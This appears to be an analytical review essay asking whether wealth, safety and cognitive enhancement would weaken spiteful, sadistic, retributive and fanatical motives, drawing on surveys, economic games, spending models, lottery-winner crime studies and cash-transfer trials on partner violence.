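# Whether abundance, security and cognitive enhancement would dampen spiteful and sadistic motives

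## The motives in question and the rival predictions

Spite, sadism, retributive desire and fanatical conviction lead people to want others to suffer or to lose something they value. Greed and carelessness also cause much harm, but a greedy or careless person would usually be content to get what they want without hurting anyone. Psychologists study the first four motives with questionnaires, and economists study them with laboratory games played for money.

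Writers on the long-term future are also interested in these motives because they expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as deeply as the industrial revolution did. They disagree about how great wealth and safety would affect people who want others to suffer. Some see this desire as a reaction to scarcity, threat and rivalry, and expect it to fade. Others expect it to last, and expect people to have more money to act on it. They also disagree about cognitive enhancement (raising a person's intelligence, knowledge or reasoning by drugs, genes, devices or AI advice), which might lead people to recognize that their hatreds are unfounded or might only help them act on those hatreds.

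### Four motives

Spite is the willingness to make yourself worse off in order to make someone else worse off. A fable in Literary Hub's *On Spite* gives a pure example. A man may have any wish, but the neighbour he hates will get double, so he asks to go blind in one eye. Everyday spite is smaller, as when a driver who is ready to leave stays in the parking space longer because somebody is waiting for it. *The Psychology of Spite and the Measurement of Spitefulness* (Marcus, Zeigler-Hill and colleagues, 2014) gives the grave example of suicide bombers who want revenge on a hated enemy.

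Marcus and colleagues require that a spiteful act leave the spiteful person worse off, which separates spite from ordinary aggression and selfishness, where the aggressor may come out ahead. Aristotle, as quoted in the philosophical article *I'll Show You*, required only that the spiteful person gain nothing by blocking another's wishes. The stricter requirement also makes spite measurable. Marcus and colleagues describe an experiment by Pillutla and Murnighan (1996) with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. Refusal normally leaves both with nothing. In one version the player who refused still got $1, and more than a third of players turned down $2 out of $20 when they knew the size of the pot and thought the proposer knew about the fallback dollar. They gave up $1 to keep $18 from a stranger, which fits the definition of spite.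 But anger predicted refusals even better than a sense of unfairness did, and a player who angrily refuses an insulting offer may be punishing a wrong. Counting refusals can't show whether the motive was spiteful or retributive.

Sadism is taking pleasure in the suffering of others, and the sadist need not give up anything to get it. *Understanding Sadism* (Buhler, 2025) lists griefing as an everyday form of sadism. Griefers ruin a stranger's online game and enjoy the stranger's frustration. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) gives the graver example of Hitler, who had the men behind the 1944 plot against him hanged with piano wire and had the hangings filmed. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, recalled that Hitler loved the film and had it shown repeatedly. Althaus and Baumann treat sadism as a matter of degree. Many people enjoy seeing a minor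 mishap befall a politician they dislike, but few would enjoy watching torture.

Retributive desire is the wish that wrongdoers suffer because they deserve it, whether or not any good follows. A customer who writes a vicious review with no hope of a refund has a mild form of it. For *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, David Althaus and several co-authors looked for a severe form by asking adults in six countries whether, if there were no hell, people ought to create one and punish the evil in it forever. To screen out careless answers, they counted only respondents who agreed, who also chose "forever" when asked how long the worst people should feel unbearable pain, and who said that at least 1% of humanity deserves it. Between 11% and 14% passed all three tests in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19% and 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. These figures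 measure what people endorse in a survey, which may be far from what they would do. The samples came from online panels, and only 1,084 of 3,082 respondents met the inclusion criteria.

Fanatical conviction combines certainty in a creed, hatred of an enemy group and readiness to use any means. People can have each part to a different degree, but Althaus and his co-authors think the worst danger needs all three, because a Nazi who weighed evidence might change his mind, and one who rejected violence would not kill his enemies. A mild case is the hyper-partisan who regards any deal with the other side as treason, and a severe one is the Islamic State fighter who burned captives alive and proudly shared the film. Strong moral belief is not enough to make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King Jr. held views that were radical for his time, but he stayed open to evidence, built coalitions and opposed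 violence. Sadism does not fully explain fanaticism either, since many fanatics will die for the cause, which self-centred people seldom do, and many followers are ordinary people in search of meaning and certainty.

Authors draw these distinctions differently. Buhler counts any intrinsic preference for more suffering as sadism, with or without pleasure, which includes retributive desire. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, write mainly about training AI systems but add notes on humans. They call an agent spiteful if it wants, at least sometimes, to frustrate what others want as an end in itself, whether or not doing so leaves it worse off, and they count vengefulness as one kind of spite. The narrower senses are more useful for asking what wealth and safety would do, because motives rooted in pleasure, a grudge or a doctrine may respond differently.

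Harm for gain can be distinguished from all of these by asking what the person would do if they could get the gain without the harm. King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo during one of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, which Althaus and his co-authors attribute mainly to greed, with colonial racism as a lesser cause. If Leopold could have had the same revenue without the cruelty, he would have had much less reason to be cruel. Indifference is harder to recognize from outside. In Buhler's example, the crowd at a bullfight may enjoy an impressive spectacle and simply not care about the bull. If so, they would enjoy it just as much if the bull felt no pain.

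### Ends and means

The Leopold question tests whether a want is what philosophers call terminal, meaning that the thing is wanted for its own sake, or instrumental, meaning that it is wanted only as a means. An interrogator who tortures for information has an instrumental want for pain, which would end if a harmless drug could make prisoners talk. Real cases are seldom this clear. Althaus and his co-authors grant that the Nazi camps, Stalin's Gulag and the Khmer Rouge's torture prison served deterrence, interrogation and social control. They argue that the suffering often went well beyond what those purposes required, which suggests that some of the people in charge also wanted it for its own sake.

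Revenge is the hardest motive to classify as instrumental or terminal, because punishing those who wrong you has an obvious use. Buhler quotes a review by Jackson and colleagues (2019), which concluded that deterrence may be among the least influential of the immediate motives for revenge. People match a punishment to the size of the offence more than to what would prevent the next one, and in laboratory games they take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again. Macé and colleagues think that deterrence probably explains why humans evolved a desire for revenge, even though the avenger is not thinking about deterrence. A motive can therefore have evolved because it was useful and still be terminal for the person who has it.

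*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al.) argues that terminal wants, the things people want for their own sake, matter more as technology improves. Disease, ageing, accidents and hunger kill far more people than murderers and armies do, and nobody intends those deaths. Deaths from infection and starvation have already fallen steeply since 1800. If people come to control most of what happens to them, outcomes will depend increasingly on what the powerful want. Much of the harm done as a means to something else should also decline, because better tools tend to offer harmless ways to reach the same end, but they cannot do this when the end is someone's suffering.

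Part of this argument is only arithmetic, because preventing accidental harm raises the share of harm that is intended. If 95 of every 100 deaths are accidental and 5 are intended, and technology prevents 90 of the accidental ones, the same 5 intended killings make up half of all deaths instead of a twentieth. For the amount of intended harm to grow, technology must also give more power to people who want to cause harm. Althaus and Baumann expect that it could, and that a sadistic ruler with advanced technology might cause suffering on an unprecedented scale. Althaus and his later co-authors add that a small group controlling a sufficiently capable AI might not even need a state. Harm for gain could survive too. They imagine regimes that profit by making conscious software work in ways that cause it to suffer.

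### Fade, persist, or set early

According to what may be called the conditions view, people turn spiteful, cruel or hateful when others threaten what they have or stand in the way of what they need. If so, removing threats and shortages would remove the cause of these motives. Nobody has been able to test this fully, because even the most powerful rulers have had to fear overthrow, illness and death, for themselves and their families. Another argument for optimism is that when machines do the work, helping others requires almost no sacrifice, so a person with only slightly more goodwill than ill will can do a great deal of good. But cruelty would require almost no sacrifice either, so this argument applies only to people who already have more goodwill than ill will.

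Several writers who worry about cruel motives accept parts of the conditions view. In an online exchange, Althaus noted that the United States is rich but also very unequal, with weak safety nets, so its bitter politics may owe more to insecurity than to boredom amid plenty. He and his co-authors make a similar point about Weimar Germany, where turmoil made an extreme ideology more attractive. Buhler cites experiments by Crockett and colleagues to suggest a biological mechanism in which scarcity lowers serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, and low serotonin leads to sadistic behaviour. Even if both links hold, they would not show that abundance removes cruelty that has other causes.

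The persistence view is that these motives are stable dispositions or settled convictions that outlast the conditions around them. Althaus and Baumann take this view of dispositions, describing the dark traits (personality traits marked by harm to or disregard for others, such as psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism, sadism and spitefulness) as relatively stable over a lifetime and partly genetic. On convictions, Althaus and his later co-authors point to creeds with fanatical elements that have survived for millennia despite repeated upheavals, and they suspect that some fanatics would still endorse their values after long reflection. Evidence for one half of the persistence view gives little support to the other, because a personality trait could last while a doctrine dies out, or the reverse.

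In the exchange about American politics, Althaus also gave a reason why wealth might make convictions matter more. Much of politics today is about means, such as how to create jobs or make things affordable. If nobody needed a job, those disagreements would end, and the remaining ones would be about what is worth wanting. He acknowledged, too, that competition for status could spread as scarcity declines.

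Laboratory games offer something to both sides. In Pillutla and Murnighan's experiment, the same low offer met more refusals when players knew how much the other side was keeping, so circumstances plainly mattered. Marcus and colleagues also report a bidding game by Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), in which players could raise the price a rival paid at no cost or risk to themselves. About a quarter did it consistently, and most did not. The circumstances were the same for everyone, and the people differed. (Harm at no cost falls outside the strict definition of spite, but it is the sort of harm that a rich world would make common.)

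Evolution complicates the conditions view. Macé and colleagues list hypotheses that competition for mates and scarce resources selected for aggression, and that competition between groups selected for hatred of outsiders. If those hypotheses are right, scarcity did cause the motives, but over many generations, so people may still inherit them after scarcity ends.

A mixed view holds that conditions during childhood shape a disposition that then persists. Buhler collects some support for it. Children who enjoy torturing animals are likely to be victims of abuse themselves, and one group of researchers links broken or troubled families to sadistic behaviour in the young. These associations do not prove that the upbringing caused the sadism, since parents also pass on genes. If the mixed view is right, abundance would make later generations gentler but leave living adults roughly as they are,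 and those adults would own and govern the first transformative AI. Althaus and his co-authors note that radical life extension could keep a dictator in power indefinitely, in which case a gentler generation might never take over.

### Motive, conduct and capacity

In *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, an essay on risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, Buhler (2025) separates the question of whether sadistic agents exist from whether they can gain decisive influence. A third question is whether people with cruel motives act on them. Better conditions could change how strong these motives are, how often people act on them, and how much harm they can do when they act, and these changes need not go in the same direction.

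Suppose a man hates his neighbour and would enjoy seeing him ruined. If he gets a good job and a house, he has more to lose from a conviction for arson, so he doesn't set the fire, but he may hate his neighbour as much as before. If he becomes a billionaire, he can easily afford to have lawyers pursue the neighbour for years, and the same hatred does more damage. A falling crime rate is therefore weak evidence that people have become kinder, because policing, comfort and the fear of losing that comfort can each lower it on their own, and rising damage doesn't prove that people have become crueller.

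To tell the predictions apart, researchers need to measure changes in the motive while holding the other two factors constant. The best evidence for the conditions view would be a lasting drop, after a windfall or the end of a threat, in what the same adults will pay to harm someone in private with no risk of punishment. Comparing rich people with poor people would not be enough, since the two groups differ in much besides money. If the same adults went on paying as much as before, or paid more once the price meant less to them, that would favour the persistence view. So would finding that believers who grew rich and safe still wanted their enemies to burn. The mixed view predicts that when a family's fortunes improve partway through raising children, the parents will stay as they were, but the younger children, who had more of the good years, will grow up less cruel than the older ones.

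## What people would spend surplus wealth on

Abundance could reduce cruelty without making anyone kinder. If very rich people want to spend their extra money on helping others, they may never spend any of it on cruelty. The argument rests on marginal utility, the satisfaction that one more dollar brings. The marginal utility of buying coats falls fast, because someone who owns nine coats has little use for a tenth. The marginal utility of helping others may not fall. A donor who cares equally about every sick child gets as much satisfaction from paying for the thousandth child's medicine as for the first.

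Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, sets out the argument that if advanced AI made people rich enough, they would spend every further dollar on others. Most people want good things for themselves and also, at least slightly, for others. While they are poor, they get more satisfaction from a dollar spent on themselves, so they spend most of their money that way. As they get richer, each extra dollar spent on themselves satisfies them less, until they get more satisfaction from spending it on others.

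In a footnote, Forethought gives the formula U(x, y) = f(x) + y for a person's utility, where x is what they buy for themselves, y is what they buy for others, and f rises more and more slowly. Each unit of y adds 1, so the person stops adding to x once another unit of it would add less than 1. Weaker altruism delays this point, but all spending beyond it still goes to others. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the people who make society's big decisions to be millions or even billions of times richer than people are now. At that level, even someone with a faint wish to do good would spend almost everything they own on it.

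### Wants without a ceiling

In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that most resources will end up serving whichever wants are slowest to be satisfied, but they doubt that those wants will be altruistic. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000, or want an ever-growing number of blissful copies of themselves or shrines to their own image. MacAskill's summary of the essay adds the example of people who collect galaxies like stamps. People can also spend without limit on trying to have more than a rival, or on an ideology that they may sincerely believe does good.

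The giving habits of today's rich offer the argument little support. Billionaires own about $16 trillion. If they earn 5% a year after inflation, they could spend $800 billion a year without touching their capital. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that they give away about $50 billion, or around 6% of that amount. Across the population, the share that people give to charity hardly rises with wealth, and within rich countries it may fall.

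The $50 billion figure is rough. Forethought starts from an estimate that people worth more than $30 million gave a total of $190 billion in 2022, notes that billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, and assumes that they give in proportion. The 6% figure counts all investment income as money that billionaires could have spent, but they reinvest most of it. Charity may account for 20% to 50% of what they actually spend, which would make the satiation argument considerably stronger. Much also depends on what the savings are for, since annual giving figures leave out money that a billionaire plans to leave to a foundation.

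Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes another pattern, in which people devote a fixed fraction of their resources to each kind of aim. The essay suggests that people behave roughly this way now, because they rarely move money between themselves and others even after learning that some charities do far more good per dollar. If the pattern held, a person who became a thousand times richer would give a thousand times as much and spend a thousand times as much on everything else they want.

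### Adding cruelty to the budget

The satiation argument covers only selfish and altruistic wants, but a want for harm is easy to add. Suppose a person divides wealth W between their own consumption (c), helping others (x) and harming others (h) to maximize ln(c) + a·x + b·h, where a and b are the values they put on a unit spent helping and a unit spent harming. Because of the logarithm, an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/c, which is a tenth when c is 10 and a thousandth when c is 1,000. The person spends each unit of money wherever it adds most. The figures below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

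Arthur does not care about the good of others (a = 0) and has a slight desire to harm them (b = 0.001). Until his wealth reaches 1,000, another unit of consumption is worth more to him than a unit of harm, so he harms nobody. Beyond 1,000, he spends every extra unit on harm. With a fortune of 1,000,000, he spends 1,000 on himself and the other 999,000, or 99.9%, on making people suffer.

Beth likes harm as much as Arthur does, but she likes helping twice as much as he does (a = 0.002). Her own consumption stops rising at 500, and beyond that she always gets more satisfaction from spending on helping than on herself or on harm. She spends nothing on harm at any level of wealth, although she would still enjoy it.

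Carl's desire to harm others is strong at first but weakens as he satisfies it. He maximises ln(c) + 0.001·x + 0.01·ln(1 + h), so the first money he spends on harm is worth ten times as much to him as the same amount spent on helping. He starts harming people once his wealth passes 100. Each further unit of harm is worth less to him, and by the time his wealth reaches 1,009 he is spending 9 units on harm and the next would be worth only 0.001, the same as a unit of help. He spends everything he gains beyond that on helping, so his spending on harm stays at 9 units.

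Dora has Carl's taste for harm and none of his concern for others. She maximises ln(c) + 0.01·ln(1 + h).

| | Harm at W = 100 | Harm at W = 1,000 | Harm at W = 10,000 | Harm at W = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur (unbounded want for harm, no altruism) | 0 | 0 | 9,000 | 999,000 |
| Beth (unbounded want for harm, stronger altruism) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carl (satiable want for harm, some altruism) | 0 | 8.9 | 9 | 9 |
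| Dora (Carl's want for harm, no altruism) | 0 | 8.9 | 98 | 9,900 |

The people in the table keep the same motives as they get richer, but Arthur does more harm, Carl does the same amount and Beth never does any. The difference depends on how each person's desire to hurt others changes as it is satisfied, and on what else they care about. It is hard to judge either from how people behave at ordinary incomes. At a wealth of 1,000, Carl is visibly cruel and Arthur has never hurt anyone, but Arthur would be much more dangerous than Carl if both became rich.

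The ceiling on Carl's spending on harm depends on his altruism. Like Carl, Dora values each extra unit of harm less than the last, but the same is true of her consumption, and she wants nothing else. She therefore follows the fixed-fraction pattern, spending about 1% of any large fortune on harm. Her spending would stop rising only if her desire for harm were fully satisfied or she began to care about something else.

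Beth's good record is also fragile, because it depends on prices. If new technology let the same money do three times as much harm while helping cost the same as before, harm would be worth 0.003 per unit to her and help 0.002. She would then spend everything beyond her first 333 units on harm. A real person would probably change less abruptly, since few people value every additional unit of something equally. If each unit of money bought ten times as much harm, Carl would raise his spending on harm only from 9 units to 9.9, but the harm to his victims would rise from 9 to 99.

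### Do wants for harm fill up?

Evidence on this is thin, and much of it is indirect. Some desires to harm have a natural limit. Someone who wants to ruin one neighbour has little reason to keep spending once the neighbour is ruined. It is less clear whether sadism has such a limit. People who want to enjoy the sight of suffering can only watch for so many hours a day, but people who simply want more suffering to exist, whom Buhler also counts as sadists, have a reason to pay for every additional victim, including those they will never see. Even pleasure-seeking sadists might not reach a limit in a world of very long lives and copied minds. If some people would want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, a sadist could feel the same way about years of cruelty.

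The ordinary desire for retribution looks possible to satisfy. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* concludes that most people want to punish a fairly small set of serious wrongdoers and don't endorse extreme or permanent suffering. Its own survey is less reassuring. Asked what share of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, more than half of the participants answered 1% or more, which is at least 80 million of the world's eight billion people. A quarter answered 7% or more, which is at least 560 million. Between 7% and 11% of participants in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 16% and 23% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, passed the survey's consistency checks and also agreed that they would create a system of eternal pain if they could.

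Taken at face value, these answers describe a desire to make a limited number of people suffer for an unlimited time. A civilisation with the resources of a galaxy might satisfy this desire with a tiny fraction of them. A desire can therefore be satiable, in the sense that matters for the spending model, and still be catastrophic for its victims.

Fanatical conviction is the most likely source of desires that no amount of wealth would satisfy. Althaus and his co-authors quote the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wrote that fanaticism "is never glutted". They observe that moral aims in general use more resources than selfish ones. Most people would be quite happy with a galaxy or two for themselves. Distant galaxies don't matter to an egoist, but they matter a great deal to someone with a plan for the whole universe. Most people also settle for what is convenient, while fanatics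 are more inclined to push their aims as far as they can.

Bentham's reason fits the spending model. He thought that piety, benevolence and honour restrain greed, lust and vengeance, much as Beth's wish to help keeps her from spending on harm. Fanaticism has no such restraint because the fanatic's conscience supports it. According to *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, fanatics may believe that inflicting extreme suffering on wrongdoers is morally good. For such a person, harm to the wicked is part of x, the good they want to do. Making them more altruistic, as they understand altruism, would not crowd out the harm and could increase it.

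History is less decisive here than it may seem. Hitler wanted a thousand-year Reich and the Islamic State wanted a global caliphate, but those are ambitions to rule, and a regime that rules everyone might run out of enemies. Althaus and his co-authors speculate that a far-future regime could keep finding new ones through a purity spiral, in which members of a movement compete to prove their commitment by demanding harsher punishments and widening the definition of an enemy. This happened in the French Revolution's Reign of Terror and in Mao's Cultural Revolution. Because competition drives the cruelty, it could escalate even if no single member had an unlimited desire to cause harm.

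The people who end up with the most wealth may also differ from the average. Forethought argues that people whose wants can be fully met may come to control few resources, because they have little reason to take risky bets with huge payoffs. They might, for instance, accept secure resources near Earth and leave the far larger but less certain ones further out to others. The argument applies to wants of every kind, so if it is right, unbounded altruists would tend to end up with more than modest ones, and Arthurs with more than Doras.

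### Buying off the cruel

An optimist could reply that Carl is easy to deal with. The 9 units he spends on harm are worth 0.023 to him, and would be worth 0.009 if he spent them on helping. If other people add about 14 units to causes he likes, that makes up the difference of 0.014, and he will give up cruelty without regret. That sum is trivial next to his fortune of 1,000,000. Shulman (2010) made a similar suggestion about AI systems in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*. If nobody can make them robustly safe, developers might still reduce the danger by building systems whose demands can be met with few resources.

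Moorhouse and MacAskill are hopeful about such bargains, which philosophers call moral trade. A minority that cares a great deal about some kind of suffering can pay a majority that hardly cares to stop causing it, and advanced AI could make the contracts reliable and cheap to arrange. They expect much less from trade when both sides have unbounded wants. The spending model gives the same result. Someone who values a unit of harm at 0.002 and a unit of help at 0.001 spends 999,500 of a 1,000,000 fortune on harm. To persuade this person to spend that money on help instead, others would have to fund another 999,500 units of help, which is almost as much as the whole fortune. Offering Arthur more comfort would not persuade him to stop either, because doubling his consumption adds 0.69 to his satisfaction, while his 999,000 units of harm add 999.

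People with unbounded wants can still trade if one outcome satisfies both sides. A sadist who only wants the thrill of watching might accept a convincing fake in which nobody suffers, but that won't satisfy the sadists Buhler describes who need to be certain that someone really suffered. Fanatics may refuse to bargain at all. Althaus and colleagues point out that no compromise could have satisfied both the Nazis and the Jews they wanted to eliminate. Many fanatics also hold what psychologists call sacred values, which they will not trade for anything, and Ginges and colleagues (2007) suggest that trying to bargain over these values can backfire.

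Paying people to refrain from cruelty also rewards threats. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her what she wants. She needs no cruel motive to do this, but if people could edit their own minds, she might give herself one. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* mentions a 2025 conversation in which MacAskill and the interviewer Rob Wiblin discussed the risk of people making themselves value suffering to strengthen their bargaining position. Paying cruel people to refrain could then create more of them than it pacified. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not looked closely into threats and are not sure that a legal system could reliably prevent them.

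Bargaining could even lead people to fund cruelty that none of them would fund alone. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a galaxy and who value a private project a thousand times as much as some aim they all share. Acting alone, each funds the private project. If they all agree to fund the shared aim instead, each gives up one galaxy's worth of the private project and gets a million galaxies' worth of the shared aim, which is a thousand times better by their own standards. Forethought hopes the shared aim would be something like creating happy civilisations, but acknowledges that people might instead agree on sadism or excessive punishment of wrongdoers. It doesn't expect such cases to dominate, because most people's values are not directly opposed.

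Of the two, punishment seems more likely to attract wide support, since most people's intuitions about it are at least partly retributive. Each supporter would prefer that others paid, which is the usual obstacle to collective funding, and governments overcome it with taxes. Voters who would never spend their own surplus on tormenting wrongdoers might still vote for the state to do it.

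## Whether relieving poverty makes adults less spiteful or violent

The spending model held people's motives fixed and described what they would buy as they got richer. On the conditions view, motives also change, so a rise in income should make the same adult less willing to hurt others. Economists have looked for this effect among herders on good and bad land, lottery winners, and poor families who received cash.

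### How want might make people cruel

A modest loss can ruin someone living close to subsistence. Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2013), in *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation*, cite a severe drought in Namibia that cut the median flock of goats from 30 to 17, below the roughly 30 to 35 a flock needs to stay viable. A rich farmer who lost 13 goats could buy more, but a poor one might lose his livelihood, so he has reason to see anyone who could make him lose an animal as a threat.

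Scarcity can also make one person's gain another's loss. If two herders share a pasture that barely feeds their animals, whatever one herd eats is lost to the other. Prediger and his co-authors point to evolutionary models in which spite can be advantageous under such conditions, because a creature that harms a competitor may end up ahead of it even if it also harms itself. On rich pasture both herds can eat their fill, so the herders have much less to gain from holding each other back.

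Hardship may also weaken restraint. *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?* (Cesarini, Isen and colleagues, 2025) describes sociological theories in which lack of money causes anger, frustration and resentment, which then lead to crime. Research on heat offers some support. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews experiments in which people can destroy each other's money, including a study by Almås and colleagues (2025) in which extreme heat made people more likely to do it. Heat differs from poverty, but the result makes it more plausible that discomfort alone can make people nastier.

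Some cruelty under scarcity is a means of survival. In rural Tanzania, Miguel (2005) found that floods and droughts led to more murders of elderly women in poor households. Relatives usually killed the victim after accusing her of witchcraft, and the death left a hungry family with one less person to feed. Enough food would remove that reason to kill. To find out whether scarcity also makes people spiteful, researchers need a setting in which people gain nothing by harming others.

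### Paying to destroy a neighbour's money

Prediger and colleagues created such a setting in late 2009 for 120 Nama herders in southern Namibia. In their joy-of-destruction game, two anonymous players each receive 10 Namibian dollars and decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to pay 1 dollar to destroy 5 of the other player's dollars. They play only once, so nobody can retaliate or build a reputation. The stakes were small but real, since a day's wage in the area was about 40 dollars. A player who destroys money ends up poorer and gets nothing for it, which fits the strict definition of spite.

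Half of the herders came from an area where the land produces 400 to 800 kilograms of plant matter per hectare, and half from an area where it produces less than 100. On the better land, 14 of 60 players (23%) paid to destroy, compared with 24 of 60 (40%) on the poorer land. If players in both areas were equally likely to do so, chance would produce a gap at least this large in this direction about 4% of the time.

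The researchers had good reason to think that the land affected the people rather than the other way round. The difference in pasture comes from the soil. Population density is almost the same in both areas, and herders need permission to settle, so spiteful people could not easily have gathered on the bad land. Both groups speak the same language, follow the same religion and have had no violent conflict since 1904. But the study compares only two areas, so some other lasting difference between them could have produced the gap.

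Many of the players who destroyed money expected to lose some themselves. The percentages in the paper imply that 15 players on the poor land and 16 on the better land thought their partner would destroy their money, so suspicion was about equally common. Of these, 14 on the poor land destroyed their partner's money, compared with 11 on the better land. Destroying could not protect their own money, because the partner's choice did not depend on theirs. It could only keep them from ending up with less than their partner. If the partner destroyed, a player who held back would finish with 5 dollars to the partner's 9, while a player who also destroyed would finish with 4 dollars, the same as the partner.

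Among players who expected no harm, 10 of 45 on the poor land destroyed money anyway, compared with 3 of 44 on the better land. These 13 people are the clearest cases of spite in the experiment because they couldn't justify their choice by expecting harm, but they are too few to estimate precisely how much scarcity matters.

Low income does not seem to explain the difference between the areas. Herders with more animals were slightly less likely to destroy money, but the difference remained after the researchers controlled for herd size. The state of the pasture predicted destruction better. In both areas, players who rated their own grazing as poor or very poor were more likely to destroy money, which suggests that competition for grass mattered more than how much each herder owned.

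The players who destroyed money were still willing to cooperate in a second game, where players could pay into a pot that benefited a group of three. All but one of the 38 destroyers contributed, and on average they gave 51% of their money, compared with 43% for everyone else. Players from the two areas contributed about equally. Prediger and his co-authors suggest that people cooperate when they can gain something together, and turn spiteful when the main danger is falling behind. If so, a herder who cooperates well in repairing a water pump could still be spiteful when dividing a fixed sum.

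Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Jeon and Mago report that Saleh (2020) found a similar pattern among Syrian refugees, with those in camp districts with fewer facilities more likely to destroy others' money. But they also report that Nigus and colleagues (2023) found more destruction in places with better market access, especially where religious norms or community punishment were weak. Markets usually make people richer, but if they also make people more competitive and less accountable to their neighbours, economic growth could reduce poverty without reducing spite.

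### What lottery winners do

Comparing two areas cannot show what happens when the same adults become richer. Lotteries provide better evidence, because chance decides who wins a large prize and who wins a small one. According to Cesarini and colleagues, men in the poorest tenth are 60 times as likely as men in the richest tenth to receive a prison sentence in a five-year period in the United States, and 20 times as likely in Sweden. Poverty might cause crime, or the same traits and troubles might lead to both, and lotteries can help distinguish between these explanations.

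Researchers matched about 280,000 Swedish lottery players to the national register of convictions and compared players who had the same chances of winning but won different amounts. For every extra $100,000 in prize money, the share convicted in the next seven years rose by 0.19 percentage points, from an average of 3.77%. The rise could easily be due to chance, but the data are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than 0.11 points.

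For the United States, they compared prison terms among 1.17 million winners with those among people who would win later. With an extra $100,000 in winnings, the share who served a prison term was 0.04 percentage points higher, against an average of 1.15%, which again could be chance. They could rule out a fall of more than about 0.07 percentage points.

These effects are far smaller than the gap in conviction rates between rich and poor would suggest. Swedes with 10% more income are 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points less likely to have a conviction. If the money itself caused this difference, lottery prizes that raise income by 10% should have a similar effect, but the lottery results rule out a fall of even 0.1 percentage points.

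But convictions are a crude measure of motive, because they include theft, drunk driving and assault. The American records do not list the offence, but Cesarini and colleagues separated the Swedish offences by type. They found no clear effect on crimes for gain or on violent crimes, though violent crime is rare and the estimate is imprecise. Within seven years, 0.64% of the players had a violent conviction, and the standard error is consistent with anything from a fall of 0.13 percentage points per $100,000 to a rise of 0.17. The study might therefore miss an effect even if a $100,000 prize cut violent convictions by a fifth.

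Even a precise figure for violent crime would combine crimes with different motives. A robber may beat someone to get a wallet, while a man who starts a fight outside a bar may be angry, drunk or enjoying himself. The study is strong evidence against the view that lack of money causes most crime, weaker evidence about violence, and only indirect evidence about spite.

The poorest players, who might have had the most to gain from a prize, showed no sign of a larger benefit. Among the poorest tenth of Swedish players, larger winnings were associated with more convictions, but this may be due to chance because the researchers tested so many groups. Money also did not clearly help the players whose age, sex and record made them most likely to offend.

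Some programmes for poorer or more troubled people have reduced crime. Mallar and Thornton (1978) found that $780 in aid, paid over 13 weeks, made released prisoners less likely to be arrested, but a larger trial soon afterwards found no effect. In several successful American programmes, people lost the money if they committed crimes. The threat of losing it may have deterred them from crime without making them less angry or spiteful.

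In *Does nothing stop a bullet like a job?*, Ludwig and Schnepel (2024) reviewed research on jobs, income support and crime. They concluded that easing hardship reduces property crime but has little systematic relationship with violent crime. They argue that this is because most violent crimes, including murder, come from passion and rage rather than a wish for money. Studies of welfare payments cited by Cesarini and his co-authors also support this distinction. They found that crimes for money become more common towards the end of the payment period, when people are running short, while domestic violence is more common when the money arrives. Emergency aid in Chicago is an exception, as Palmer, Phillips and Sullivan (2019) found fewer arrests for violence and more for property crime.

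Money may also improve a person's temper less than the stress argument assumes. In *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being* (2018), Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players and found that large prizes increased life satisfaction for over a decade but had smaller effects on happiness and mental health. If rage depends more on daily mood than on life satisfaction, much of it would remain after a windfall.

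### Cash and violence between partners

Trials in poorer countries are more encouraging. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, a meta-analysis by Baranov and colleagues (2021) of 14 cash-transfer studies found that the transfers reduced physical or sexual partner violence by an average of 4 percentage points, controlling behaviour by 4 and emotional abuse by 2. These trials measured aggression within couples but not spite. A husband may hit his wife because he wants her money, is under strain or likes to dominate her.

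A trial in Kenya helps to separate these motives. It tested what the International Growth Centre's *Cash* calls the "economic hypothesis", that if poverty causes domestic violence, relieving poverty should reduce it. The charity GiveDirectly sent money to poor households with no conditions attached, and either the husband or the wife was chosen at random to receive it. *Income Changes and Intimate Partner Violence* (Haushofer, Ringdal and colleagues, 2019) reports that payments to women, averaging $709, reduced physical violence by 0.26 standard deviations (a unit based on how much violence varies from one woman to another) and sexual violence by 0.22. Payments to men reduced physical violence by 0.18 but did not reduce sexual violence.

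Haushofer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which husbands dislike hitting their wives but do it to get resources. A husband who receives cash has less need to take resources from his wife, so he hits her less. In the model, sexual violence brings a husband pleasure but no resources, so making him richer gives him no reason to stop. Sexual violence fell only when the wife received the money, perhaps because she was then more able to refuse or leave. If the model is right, greater wealth can remove the motive for physical violence because that motive is instrumental. Husbands want sexual violence for its own sake, so wealth reduces it only by strengthening the victim. The model is an interpretation, since the trial did not observe what husbands felt.

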